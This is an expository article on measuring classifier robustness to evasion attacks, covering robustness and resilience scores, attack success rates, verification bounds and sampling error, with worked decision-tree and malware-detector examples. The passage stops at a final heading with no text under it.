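# Robustness and resilience of classifiers under evasion attacks

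## Evasion attacks and the per-input robustness score

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a file, an email or a photograph, and returns a label, such as "malicious" or "benign". Engineers usually build one by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program until it reproduces the labels on a large set of examples. They then measure its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, on a separate test set whose correct labels they already know. Accuracy is a reasonable guide to performance as long as nobody is trying to fool the classifier. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input at prediction time, after training is over, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually report a classifier's robustness to such attacks as a percentage of the test set.

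If a vendor reports that its malware detector is 70% robust, an attacker's success rate can be higher or lower than 30%, depending on what the vendor counted and how the attacker obtains the files.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes how evasion attacks on malware detectors usually work. The attacker modifies a malicious program so that it still does its work but the detector labels it benign. A metamorphic engine, for example, rewrites the program's machine code without changing its behaviour. The detector classifies the file only by its measured features, and the rewriting shifts those just far enough to change the label.

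### Stability, robustness and the score r

Any measure of robustness has to start with what the attacker can do. The attacker's reach at an input x, written A(x), is the set of all versions of x that the attacker can produce, including x itself. For images, researchers usually take A(x) to be a small ball containing every image that differs from x by at most δ, the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255 per colour value, about 3% of the full range.

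A ball makes sense when a human viewer should not notice the change, but it suits malware poorly. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can change any number of them as long as the program still works. Their A(x) contains every program that the attacker can reach from x through any number of permitted transformations.

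Either way, we assume that every version in A(x) has the same correct label as x. For example, a modified program that still steals passwords is still malware. For images, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist attack, uses radii small enough that the true label should not change.

*Beyond Robustness*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, takes the following two definitions from Ranzato and Zanella's *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2020). Here, g(x) is the label that the classifier g gives to x.

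- g is **stable** at x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x).
- g is **robust** at x if g(x) is the correct label of x and g is stable at x.

At a stable input, no change available to the attacker alters the label. Stability alone does not make a classifier useful, because a detector that labels every file benign is stable at every input, against every attacker, and never catches anything. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that where a classifier is confidently wrong, a proof of stability guarantees only that it stays wrong for all nearby inputs. Robustness therefore requires a correct label as well as stability.

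The robustness score r is then a simple count:

r = (number of test inputs at which g is robust) / (number of test inputs)

Papers on neural networks mostly call this number robust accuracy. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which we write as a, because g correctly labels every input at which it is robust. The two are equal at δ = 0, since A(x) then contains only x.

Ranzato and Zanella also name the other inputs in the test set. An input that the classifier labels correctly but not stably is fragile. A mislabeled input is vulnerable if its label is stable and broken if it is not. The robust and fragile shares add up to accuracy, so a − r is the fragile share, the proportion of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can cause it to mislabel.

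### Ten inputs

Take a test set of ten inputs. For each one, measure the distance to the nearest wrongly labelled point, meaning the nearest point to which the classifier gives some label other than the input's correct one. Let the distances be

0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3.

The first distance is 0 because the classifier already gets that input wrong, so accuracy is 0.9. An attacker with radius δ can cause a wrong label at exactly the inputs whose distance is at most δ. At δ = 0.5, these are the inputs at 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier is robust at the other seven, so r = 0.7, which is the vendor's 70%.

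Such distances are practical to compute for some classifiers, including decision trees. A decision tree labels an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, so each of its end points, or leaves, covers a box in the space of inputs. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find the smallest change that pushes x into each box with a wrong label, then take the least of these. The calculation is much harder for neural networks and for classifiers that combine many trees.

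### Attack success rate

Researchers who study attacks tend to report an attack success rate instead of r, and they do not all use the same denominator.

One convention divides by all test inputs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) does this and treats the result as robust accuracy seen from the attacker's side, in other words 1 − r. In the example that gives 3/10, or 30%, provided that the input which was wrong from the start counts as a success. The other convention divides by the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, as in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). The attacker now gets no credit for the classifier's own mistake and flips two inputs out of nine, or 22%. In general the second rate is

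(a − r) / a = 1 − r/a.

For someone deciding whether to trust the detector's labels when every file might be under attack, 30% is the relevant figure, because a wrong label does its harm whoever caused it. The 22% isolates the damage that the attack adds, which is what one wants when comparing attacks on classifiers of different accuracy. Both rates depend on the radius:

| Attack radius δ | Score r | Share of all inputs that end up wrong | Share of correctly classified inputs flipped |
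|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 90% | 89% |

A score means little without its radius, and even with the radius it describes robustness at only that one value. A second classifier with distances of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and seven of 0.55 would also score 0.7 at δ = 0.5, but it would score 0 at δ = 0.6, where the first classifier scores 0.6. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the radius for this reason.

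Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use another variant in *RobustBlack*. They count every input whose label changes and divide by all inputs. They note that this equals 1 − r when accuracy is 100%. At lower accuracy the two can differ. In the example, their rate is 20%, or 30% if the attack also changes the label of the input that was already misclassified, possibly to the correct one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares true success rates with estimates made without matching each attacked image to its original. Across 36 models and 19 attacks, the estimates were 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because the attacks corrected some images that the models had misclassified.

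Published scores near 70% are easy to find. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model from the RobustBench leaderboard at 70.69%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (2026) has an accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Under attack, it misclassifies 24.7% of all images, including the 6.4% it gets wrong without an attack. The attack causes it to misclassify 19.6% of the images it otherwise gets right.

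Robustness scores for malware detectors can be calculated over a different set of inputs. Gimenez and colleagues tested each detector on 200 malicious files that it had already caught, running eight attacks on each file with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. Gradient-boosted trees, a detector made of many decision trees trained one after another, scored 75% on a widely used set of file features, so a quarter of the detected malware got past it under at least one attack. The score excludes malware that the detector originally missed. It also excludes harmless files, because malware authors don't want those flagged. If all ten inputs in the example were malicious, its classifier would score 7/9, or 78%, by this method instead of 70%. The worst detector in the study, which labels a file by its nearest neighbours among the training examples, scored 0% because all 200 files got past it.

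### Tested scores and proved scores

All this assumes that r is known. But stability is defined over every version in A(x), and a ball contains infinitely many, so nobody can test them one at a time. Instead, researchers use attacks to find upper bounds on r and proofs to find lower bounds.

A successful attack shows that a classifier is not robust on an input, because it produces a wrongly labelled version of that input, but a failed attack does not show that the classifier is robust. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states a proposition that for some models the safety claim is false and yet the attack returns "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A tested score can therefore err only by overstating robustness. If a weak attack on the ten inputs finds the wrong label at distance 0.2 but misses the one at 0.4, the tester will report a score of 0.8.

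The size of the overstatement depends on the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the scores of many models which had looked reliable fell significantly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Croce and colleagues use for their leaderboard. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the inputs that survived the earlier ones. This follows the rule in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an input counts as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Scoring each attack separately can hide losses. For example, if one attack flips only the input at 0.2 and another only the input at 0.4, each alone yields a score of 0.8, but together they yield the true score of 0.7. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), many assessments still rely on unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and the resulting scores can give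 a false sense of security.

A verifier works in the opposite direction. It is a program that tries to prove that the classifier is stable at x, and where it succeeds no attack inside A(x) can work, however clever. An exact verifier always reaches a verdict, so it yields r itself. For neural networks and for ensembles of trees, exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, which is why most verifiers for large models settle for less. They replace the set of outputs that the attacker could cause with a larger set that is easier to handle. If even the larger set contains no wrong label, the proof stands. If it does contain one, the verifier cannot tell whether the wrong label is real or a product of the enlargement, and the input goes down as unproved. The share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier proves stable is a certified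 lower bound, written r̂. Putting both sides together,

r̂ ≤ r ≤ tested score.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds can be wide. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and two co-authors (2026) studied a network that classifies handwritten digits and whose score was at most 48%. A fast verifier proved 14% of the inputs robust. A slower, more precise one proved only 22%, partly because it often failed to finish. Counting every input that either verifier proved robust raised the figure to 36%. So 14% and 48% were both defensible figures for the same network at the same radius, and the true score was between 36% and 48%.

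A classifier with a low r̂ may still be robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that networks trained on attacked examples resist attacks well but are generally hard to verify, whereas networks trained for easy verification often lose accuracy on unattacked inputs. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds off their leaderboard because these are often far below the true values.

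Proofs of robustness also have limits, both in certainty and in scope. Randomized smoothing, a popular technique, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and Brau and colleagues stress that its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks built to behave differently depending on the arithmetic of the computer that runs them. One of these labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The leading verifiers in the study did not cover every way such a network could run once deployed.

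The difference between testing and proof matters to the vendor's customer because a tested score of 70% means that an attacker with the stated reach who searches well enough will get at least 30% of the test inputs mislabeled, whereas a proved score of 70% means that no attacker with that reach can get more than 30% mislabeled.

### Where the attack starts

If the vendor used an exact verifier and r really is 0.7, a capable attacker at δ = 0.5 always gets a wrong label from three of the ten inputs and never from the other seven. The 30% failure rate is an average over inputs. It gives the attacker's success rate only if attacks start from each input about as often as it appears in the test set.

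That may hold for an attacker who has to work with whatever files come along. A malware author who can choose the starting file can pick the one at distance 0.2 rather than the one at distance 3, so their success rate could be 100%. The ten inputs are also only a sample, and very similar files that could just as well have been in the test set could lie closer to a wrong label. Calzavara and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, resilience, with this in mind. The score r gives every test input equal weight, and the vendor's 70% contains no information about which inputs an attacker will start from or who chooses them.

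## Resilience and how it relates to robustness

Calzavara and colleagues argued against the robustness score in December 2021, and a journal version followed in 2022. They object that a proof of robustness at x does not cover a nearby input z that might have appeared instead. A classifier can therefore score well because its test inputs happened to be points where it is robust.

### The definition

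The neighbourhood of x, written N(x), is the set of inputs that might have occurred in place of x, including x itself. The evaluator decides which inputs belong in it. In the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, it contains every input that differs from x by at most ε, the neighbourhood radius, in each feature.

- g is **resilient** at x if g is robust at x and stable at every z in N(x).

The resilience score R is again a count:

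R = (number of test inputs at which g is resilient) / (number of test inputs)

N(x) and A(x) usually both contain slightly altered versions of x, but N(x) represents chance variation, while A(x) contains the versions an attacker could choose. An input is first drawn at random from N(x), and the attacker then picks an altered version of that input. For a spam filter, N(x) might contain the same message with a few more words or a later timestamp, while A(x) contains the rewordings a spammer could send without losing the sales pitch.

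R never exceeds r, because every resilient input is robust by definition and both scores have the same denominator. Together with the earlier inequality, this gives R ≤ r ≤ a. At ε = 0 the neighbourhood contains only x, so R equals r. Increasing ε adds conditions without removing any, so R can only fall or stay the same.

Other authors define resilience without reference to the neighbours of test inputs. *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) measures how badly a learning algorithm can perform after an attacker has altered a limited number of its training examples. In *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a defence is resilient if it can quickly update a deployed model once a new type of attack appears.

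### Two similar test sets

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small decision tree over two features. The tree first tests whether feature 1 is at most 10. If so, it outputs +1 when feature 2 is at most 5, and −1 otherwise. If not, the threshold on feature 2 is 8.

The attacker may change both features as long as the sizes of the two changes add up to at most 0.75. This sum is the L1 distance. The neighbourhood contains every input in which neither feature differs from x by more than 0.5. This is a limit on the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single feature.

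The tree labels the input (8, 6) as −1. Suppose that label is correct. The tree is robust there because an attacker would have to lower feature 2 to 5 to get a +1, a change of 1, which is more than 0.75. It is not resilient there because a change of 0.5 is enough to get a +1 from the neighbouring input (8, 5.5). At (8, 2), where the nearest −1 is 3 away, the tree is both robust and resilient if +1 is the correct label. Away from the corners of the tree's boundary, a correctly labelled input must be more than 0.75 from the boundary for the tree to be robust there, and more than 1.25 from it for the tree to be resilient.

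The paper then draws two test sets of ten inputs each, close to one another and equally representative of the same data. The tree labels nine inputs correctly in each set, so its accuracy is 0.9 on both. The attacker can flip two of the nine in the first set, so r = 0.7, and five in the second, so r = 0.4. An evaluator who happened to draw the first set would report a much safer classifier than one who drew the second, although the tree, the attacker and the source of the data are the same.

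Resilience is 0.4 on both sets. In the first, three of the seven robust inputs have an unstable neighbour, as (8, 6) does, so four are resilient. In the second, all four robust inputs are resilient.

The example is constructed, and its neighbourhood is large compared with the attack. It shows that a gap of this size can occur, but it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

### When resilience is robustness against a larger attack

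In many cases, resilience is ordinary robustness against a stronger attacker. This follows from the definitions given by Calzavara and colleagues, although they do not state it.

Let B(x) be everything the attacker can produce from any neighbour of x, that is, the union of the sets A(z) for z in N(x). If g gives every input in B(x) the correct label of x, then g is always resilient at x. It is robust at x because B(x) contains x and all of A(x). It is also stable at each neighbour z, because B(x) contains z and all of A(z), and g gives them all the same label.

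The converse needs a condition on the attacker. It must be possible to get from x to any neighbour z by a chain of steps

x = z₀, z₁, z₂, …, zₖ = z

that stays inside N(x), where each step is a change the attacker could make. Now suppose g is resilient at x. It is stable at z₀, so z₁ has the same label as z₀. It is stable at z₁, so z₂ has that label too, and so on along the chain until z. Every neighbour therefore has the label of x. Stability at z then extends the same label to all of A(z), and because g is robust at x, the label is the correct one for x. So g gives every input in B(x) the correct label of x.

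The direction of a step does not matter. If the attacker could change z₁ into z₀ but not z₀ into z₁, stability at z₁ would still mean that z₀ and z₁ have the same label. The condition therefore covers a spammer who can add words to a message but not remove any.

When A(x) and N(x) are balls in the same norm and δ is above zero, the condition always holds, because one can walk from x to z in a straight line in steps no longer than δ. B(x) is then the ball of radius δ + ε. Nothing in B(x) is further from x than that, since the neighbour is at most ε away and the attacker adds at most δ. And any point within δ + ε of x can be reached by going up to ε along the straight line towards it and leaving the rest to the attacker. Therefore

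R at attack radius δ and neighbourhood radius ε = r at attack radius δ + ε.

In the ten-input example, the distances to the nearest wrong label were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. At δ = 0.5, the classifier is robust at seven of these inputs. With ε = 0.4, it is resilient only where the distance is more than 0.9. Five of the ten inputs meet this condition, so R = 0.5. The classifier is robust but not resilient at the inputs with distances 0.6 and 0.8.

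The table adds the second classifier from the earlier comparison, which has distances of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and seven values of 0.55. The attack radius is 0.5 throughout.

| Neighbourhood radius ε | δ + ε | R, first classifier | R, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Resilience is most useful in cases like this, where both classifiers have a robustness score of 0.7 but the second has almost no margin. An ε of 0.05 is enough to show this, and a plot of r against the attack radius would show it too.

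Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that R still depends on the test set, but say that it depends on it much less than r does. This cannot be true in general if R is equivalent to a robustness score at a larger radius. For example, replacing the input at distance 1.0 with a neighbour at 0.8 lowers R from 0.5 to 0.4 but leaves r at 0.7.

If the chain condition holds, R is a lower bound on the robustness score after each test input is replaced by any neighbour with the same correct label. This is because, when g is resilient at x, it is robust at every neighbour that shares x's correct label. If all neighbours share their test input's correct label, some choice of replacements lowers the score to exactly R, since every input at which g is not resilient has a neighbour at which g is not robust. In the example, the worst choice moves the inputs at 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.4, which lowers r from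 0.7 to 0.5.

When δ = 0, the attacker cannot take any steps, so the chain condition fails, every input is stable, and R equals the accuracy, 0.9, for any ε. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.4, R drops to 0.7, the robustness score at 0.41. Even a tiny δ lets the attacker exploit a change of label anywhere in N(x), because some neighbours lie right next to the change.

If the attack and the neighbourhood have different shapes, the equivalence can still hold, but B(x) is no longer a ball. In the two-feature example, it is an octagon that extends 1.25 along each axis but only 0.875 in each feature along the diagonals. In most of the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, the attacker may change one feature by up to δ, while neighbours may differ from x in every feature. Changing one feature at a time connects x to every neighbour, so resilience in those experiments is robustness against an attacker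 who can shift every feature by ε and one of them by a further δ.

### Features the attacker cannot change

The equivalence fails when N(x) contains inputs that no chain of attacks connects. The simplest case is a feature that varies between inputs but that the attacker cannot change. Calzavara and colleagues include such features in their attacker model by setting the permitted change to zero.

Suppose a website uses a decision tree to find spam accounts, and one feature is the account's age in years, which the site records itself. The tree labels accounts above 10 legitimate and accounts below 10 spam. Let x be a legitimate account aged 10.2, and let ε = 0.5, so that N(x) includes accounts aged from 9.7 to 10.7. The label changes within N(x), but an attacker cannot exploit this because the owner of a 9.9-year-old account cannot make it look 10.1 years old. If the tree uses no other feature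 near x, it is stable at every neighbour and therefore resilient at x. It would not be robust at x against an attacker who could change the age by 0.5 or more, since lowering the age by just over 0.2 crosses the split.

Whether resilience gives the better answer here depends on whether the 9.9-year-old account is really spam. If it is, the tree classifies both accounts correctly, and a verdict based on a larger attack radius would be unfair. If it is legitimate, the tree misclassifies an input very similar to x, and R does not reflect the error. The floor described above then no longer holds, because an evaluator who drew the 9.9-year-old account instead of x would have recorded a lower robustness score.

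In the extreme case, a tree that uses only unchangeable features is stable everywhere, so R = r = a at every ε. This result is correct as a statement about attacks, but it is useless for checking whether the test set was favorable by chance, because the score stays the same however large the evaluator makes ε.

The same gap can arise in malware detection. Suppose the programs in N(x) have similar measured features, but no transformation that keeps a program working turns one into another. Then a classifier can be stable at each program and still give them different labels.

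### The true labels of neighbours

Resilience requires the classifier to be correct at x but only stable at the neighbours, because, as Calzavara and colleagues explain, the evaluator does not know the neighbours' correct labels. Labels exist only for the test inputs, not for the infinitely many inputs around them.

With unchangeable features, errors at neighbours therefore go unnoticed. Where the chain condition holds, stability instead requires every neighbour to have the label of x, whether or not that label is right for them. If the true boundary between the classes runs through N(x), a classifier is penalised for following it.

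Suppose inputs have a single feature, and those above 0 truly belong to one class and those below 0 to the other. A perfect classifier puts its threshold at 0. Let x = 0.7, and suppose the attacker can move an input by up to δ = 0.5 and the neighbours of x are the inputs within ε = 0.4 of it. The perfect classifier is robust at x because the attacker can get no lower than 0.2. It is not resilient at x, because an attacker starting from the neighbour 0.3 can reach −0.2, where the classifier correctly changes its label. A worse classifier with its threshold at −0.3 mislabels everything between −0.3 and 0, but it is resilient at x because no attack from a neighbour gets below −0.2. It is more vulnerable on the other side of the boundary, where an input at −0.7 is now only 0.4 from a wrong label. On a test set with few inputs on that side, though, the worse classifier could score higher for resilience.

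The robustness score doesn't have this problem because every version in A(x) is assumed to have the same correct label as x. Resilience would need every version in A(z) to have the same correct label as z, for every neighbour z, and the move from 0.3 to −0.2 violates this condition. If no attack on any neighbour could change the true label, the chain argument would apply to the true labels too, and all the neighbours would share x's correct label. The objection therefore applies only where N(x) extends close enough to the true boundary for an "attack" to produce a real member of the other class.

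Theorists raised this difficulty about robustness before anyone proposed resilience. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) compare two definitions of the risk that an attack succeeds on a randomly drawn input x. Under the definition they call constant-in-the-ball, an attack succeeds if it finds a version of x that the classifier gives a label other than the correct label of x. This risk is the probability that the classifier is not robust, as robustness is defined here. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, an attack succeeds if it finds a version of x that the classifier gives a label other than that version's own correct label.

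Under the first definition, even a perfect classifier can have a positive risk. Gourdeau and colleagues give the extreme example of a parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true labelling function has a risk of 1 against an attacker who can flip a single bit. Under the second definition, the true labelling function always has a risk of 0. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer this definition for their theory, but it requires the evaluator to know correct labels away from the labelled examples. Neither risk bounds the other. A classifier that gives every point in a ball around x the label of x has no risk under the first definition, but it has some under the second if the true label changes inside the ball.

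*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) lists another definition, under which an attack counts only if the altered input keeps the true label of the original. Under this rule, the move from 0.3 to −0.2 would not count against the perfect classifier. But applying the rule also requires knowing where the true label changes, which the evaluator does not know. Resilience can be measured without this knowledge, but a low R can then mean either a weak classifier or a neighbourhood that crosses the true boundary.

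How much this matters depends on the data. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends choosing the definition to suit the problem and notes that the constant-in-the-ball version may be more appropriate when a wide margin separates the classes. For resilience, the margin must be even wider, because it has to cover δ + ε rather than δ alone.

### Choosing ε

A sensible ε has to be large enough to cover inputs that could have come up and small enough to stay clear of the other class. The first requirement depends on how the data arise. If a clinic measures the same patient twice and a reading typically shifts by 2% of its range, then ε = 0.02 on that feature matches the typical variation between measurements. A small ε is harder to justify for photographs. Two pictures of the same cat taken a second apart usually differ greatly in at least some pixels, so a small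 ball around the first picture contains mostly copies of it with faint noise added, and not the second picture.

Calzavara and colleagues vary δ with the dataset, reasoning that an attack that works against models for one dataset may be too strong or too weak for another. They come closest to justifying ε with a check in one experiment, where they replaced test inputs with random neighbours, kept the old labels, and considered only cases in which the classifier's accuracy stayed about the same. This check would catch an ε so large that many neighbours land in the wrong class, but would miss one that lets only a few cross the boundary. Those few matter because R depends on the least favourable neighbour, not a random one.

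The second requirement is easier to test, because the evaluator can measure how far apart the classes are. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) set the radius for random noise to half the smallest distance between any two examples with different labels. Balls of that radius around differently labelled examples do not overlap, so a classifier could in principle avoid any loss of accuracy from the noise. In the same-norm case, the corresponding rule for resilience is that δ + ε should be at most this radius.

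For CIFAR-10, the rule allows ε to be as large as 19/255 at the usual attack radius of δ = 8/255. Siedel and colleagues find that the closest pair of differently labelled images is 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, and δ + ε can be at most half that distance, or 27/255. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the classes in four image datasets are separated by three to seven times the usual attack radius, except for a handful of very noisy examples. If the separation is 3δ, δ + ε can be at most 1.5δ, so ε can be at most half of δ.

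Tabular datasets vary much more. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, measured 13 datasets with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the diabetes dataset, which Calzavara and colleagues also used, the closest pair with different labels is 0.11 apart, so the rule's limit is half of that, 0.055. The resilience experiments on this dataset use δ = 0.03 and mostly ε = 0.01, and the total of 0.04 is within the limit. The largest ε they use is 0.05, which brings the total to 0.08 and exceeds it. Because the attacker in these experiments changes only one feature, the rule is stricter than necessary, and a total above 0.055 does not prove that the requirements conflict.

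For the breast cancer data, Moshkovitz and colleagues again find a distance of 0.11 between the closest two patients with different diagnoses, but the resilience experiments use δ = 0.15 and ε of 0.05 or more. An attacker with that δ can shift a single feature by more than this distance. It is unclear whether this is a real conflict, because the two patients may differ in several features, and the resilience experiments used a version of the data with an extra feature that could increase the distance between them.

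In other tabular datasets, some examples are too close together to leave room for a neighbourhood around each one. The closest pair in a dataset of spam emails is 0.000063 apart, so almost any ε worth testing would impose contradictory requirements. In a dataset on criminal reoffending, Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove 32% of the examples so that no two nearly identical ones had different labels. If two identical inputs have different labels, no classifier can be accurate or resilient at both.

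Separation has two weaknesses as a guide. First, the distance depends on which examples were collected, and adding more can only shrink it. A gap between examples also does not show where the true boundary lies, only that no labelled example contradicts the chosen radius. Second, the smallest distance may come from a single unusual pair and be needlessly strict. On a two-feature dataset where half the smallest distance was 0.004, Siedel and colleagues got the best accuracy on unaltered test data from a model trained with noise of up to 0.007.

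One alternative is to let the radius vary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give each example a radius of at most half the distance to its nearest neighbour with a different label. In their illustration, one pair of oppositely labelled examples is 0.2 apart and another is 1.1 apart. A single radius for both pairs could be at most 0.1, though the second pair alone would allow 0.55. An evaluator could similarly set ε at each test input to half the distance minus δ. R would then no longer penalise a classifier for respecting the known labels. However, the test would be weakest where examples with different labels are close together, which is where an attacker needs to change an input least.

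Chowdhury and Urner also prove a limit on how much accuracy is lost by optimising for robustness at a fixed radius. Let s be the share of inputs that lie within that radius of the most accurate possible classifier's boundary. A classifier that is optimal for robustness at that radius is at most s less accurate than the most accurate one. In the same-norm case, this bound also applies to a classifier chosen to maximise resilience over the whole distribution, with δ + ε as the radius. If 2% of inputs lie within δ + ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, maximising resilience lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But they also construct data for which a radius only slightly too large makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

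Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) address the same boundary problem explicitly in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the input space into cells small enough that each should have a single true label. In their two-feature example, half the smallest distance between the classes is 0.004013, so they use 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. They expect few cells to contain examples with different labels, and they cautiously count any that do as certain failures. Resilience is also cautious when a neighbourhood crosses the boundary, but R alone doesn't show how often that happened. An evaluator could also report how many test inputs have a differently labelled example within δ + ε.

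Zhao and colleagues also weight each cell by how likely inputs from it are in actual use. The neighbours in N(x) are unweighted, so one that would turn up once in a million draws can make the classifier non-resilient at x just as a common one can. This strictness may be right if the attacker can wait for a rare input or choose where to start, but it overstates the danger if the attacker takes inputs as they come.

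### Stating the two radii separately

If only the sum of δ and ε matters when both use the same norm, an evaluator could report robustness at radius 0.9 instead of resilience at radii 0.5 and 0.4. The result would be the same, and any robustness verifier could compute it.

Reporting δ and ε separately is still useful because they rest on different evidence. δ is a claim about what an attacker can do, which a security analyst can dispute, while ε is a claim about how much inputs vary on their own, which can be checked against the data. Someone who reads only "robust at 0.9" may correctly object that no attacker could make so large a change, without realizing that the 0.9 also includes natural variation.

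Reporting both scores also separates two sources of loss. The first classifier in the table falls from an accuracy of 0.9 to r = 0.7 because of the attack, and then to R = 0.5 because inputs might have been slightly different. For the second classifier, the same two losses are 0.2 and 0.7, so its r of 0.7 depends almost entirely on where the test inputs happened to lie. If analysts later conclude that attackers can manage only δ = 0.1, they can change δ and keep ε. The second classifier's R at ε = 0.4 would then rise from 0 to 0.7, since seven of its inputs are more than 0.5 from a wrong label.

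A single radius is not enough when the attacker can change only some features. In the spam-account example, a radius of 0.9 on every feature would treat the account's age as something the attacker can change, while a radius of 0.5 on only the changeable features would omit the variation between accounts. Describing this case requires a definition with separate sets for the attacker's changes and for chance variation, though such a definition still doesn't determine whether the tree classifies the 9.9-year-old account correctly.

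## How much a robustness score depends on the test set drawn

The case for resilience began with a decision tree that scored 0.7 for robustness on one test set and 0.4 on a similar one. Either bias or noise could produce such a gap. Bias makes scores wrong on average however many inputs the evaluator tests, which is a reason to replace the measure. Noisy scores are right on average but vary between test sets. Testing more inputs reduces this variation, so noise is only a reason to use a larger test set or report an error bar.

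### The standard error of r

The score r estimates population robustness, the probability that the classifier is robust at a fresh input drawn from the data distribution. If the evaluator draws the test inputs independently from that distribution, each has this probability of counting towards r. The average of r over all possible test sets therefore equals population robustness, which makes r unbiased. Similarly, Mu and Lim (2025) observe in *Get Global Guarantees* that a certified score, the share of test inputs that a verifier proves robust, is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the verifier would prove a random input robust. A larger test set therefore makes both scores more precise but does not remove the difference between them.

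The typical distance between r and population robustness is the standard error,

√(r(1 − r)/n),

where n is the number of test inputs. In the constructed example n is 10. If population robustness is 0.55, halfway between the two scores, the standard error is 0.16, and two independent test sets of ten differ by 0.3 or more about 26% of the time. The two sets in the example are near copies of each other, not independent draws, because Calzavara and colleagues wanted to show that small shifts are enough. But an evaluator who has a single test set of ten faces the uncertainty of an independent draw anyway.

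A confidence interval would have shown this. By Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, 7 out of 10 gives a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.89, and 4 out of 10 gives one from 0.17 to 0.69. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson's method over the textbook interval, r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is too narrow for small test sets. In the paper's simulations with 100 data points, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When every input passes, the standard error is 0 and the textbook interval shrinks to a single point. The paper is about language model tests, but its simulations concern simple pass rates such as r.

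With r near 0.7, a 95% margin of 0.05 requires about 320 inputs, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 8,100.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe testing on a set of inputs as the common way to estimate a network's robustness over all inputs, and they note that it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set. That is right for any particular unseen input. For the share of unseen inputs at which the classifier is robust, a guarantee does exist, as long as they come from the same distribution. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives one from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size. If a verifier certifies a share r̂ of n randomly drawn inputs, then with probability at least 1 − ψ the population share is at least

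r̂ − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2n)).

At 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.11 for 154 inputs and 0.012 for 11,907. The paper studies random input changes rather than attacks, but the step from sample to population is the same for both.

All these formulas require independent test inputs. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of exam questions that share a reading passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage gets several questions wrong. Malware has a similar structure, since many files are variants from a few families. For a test set of 200 independent files with r = 0.7, the standard error is 0.03. If the files instead come from 20 families of ten, and all the files in a family give the same result, the effective sample size is 20 and the standard error is 0.10.

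### One hundred noisy copies of each test set

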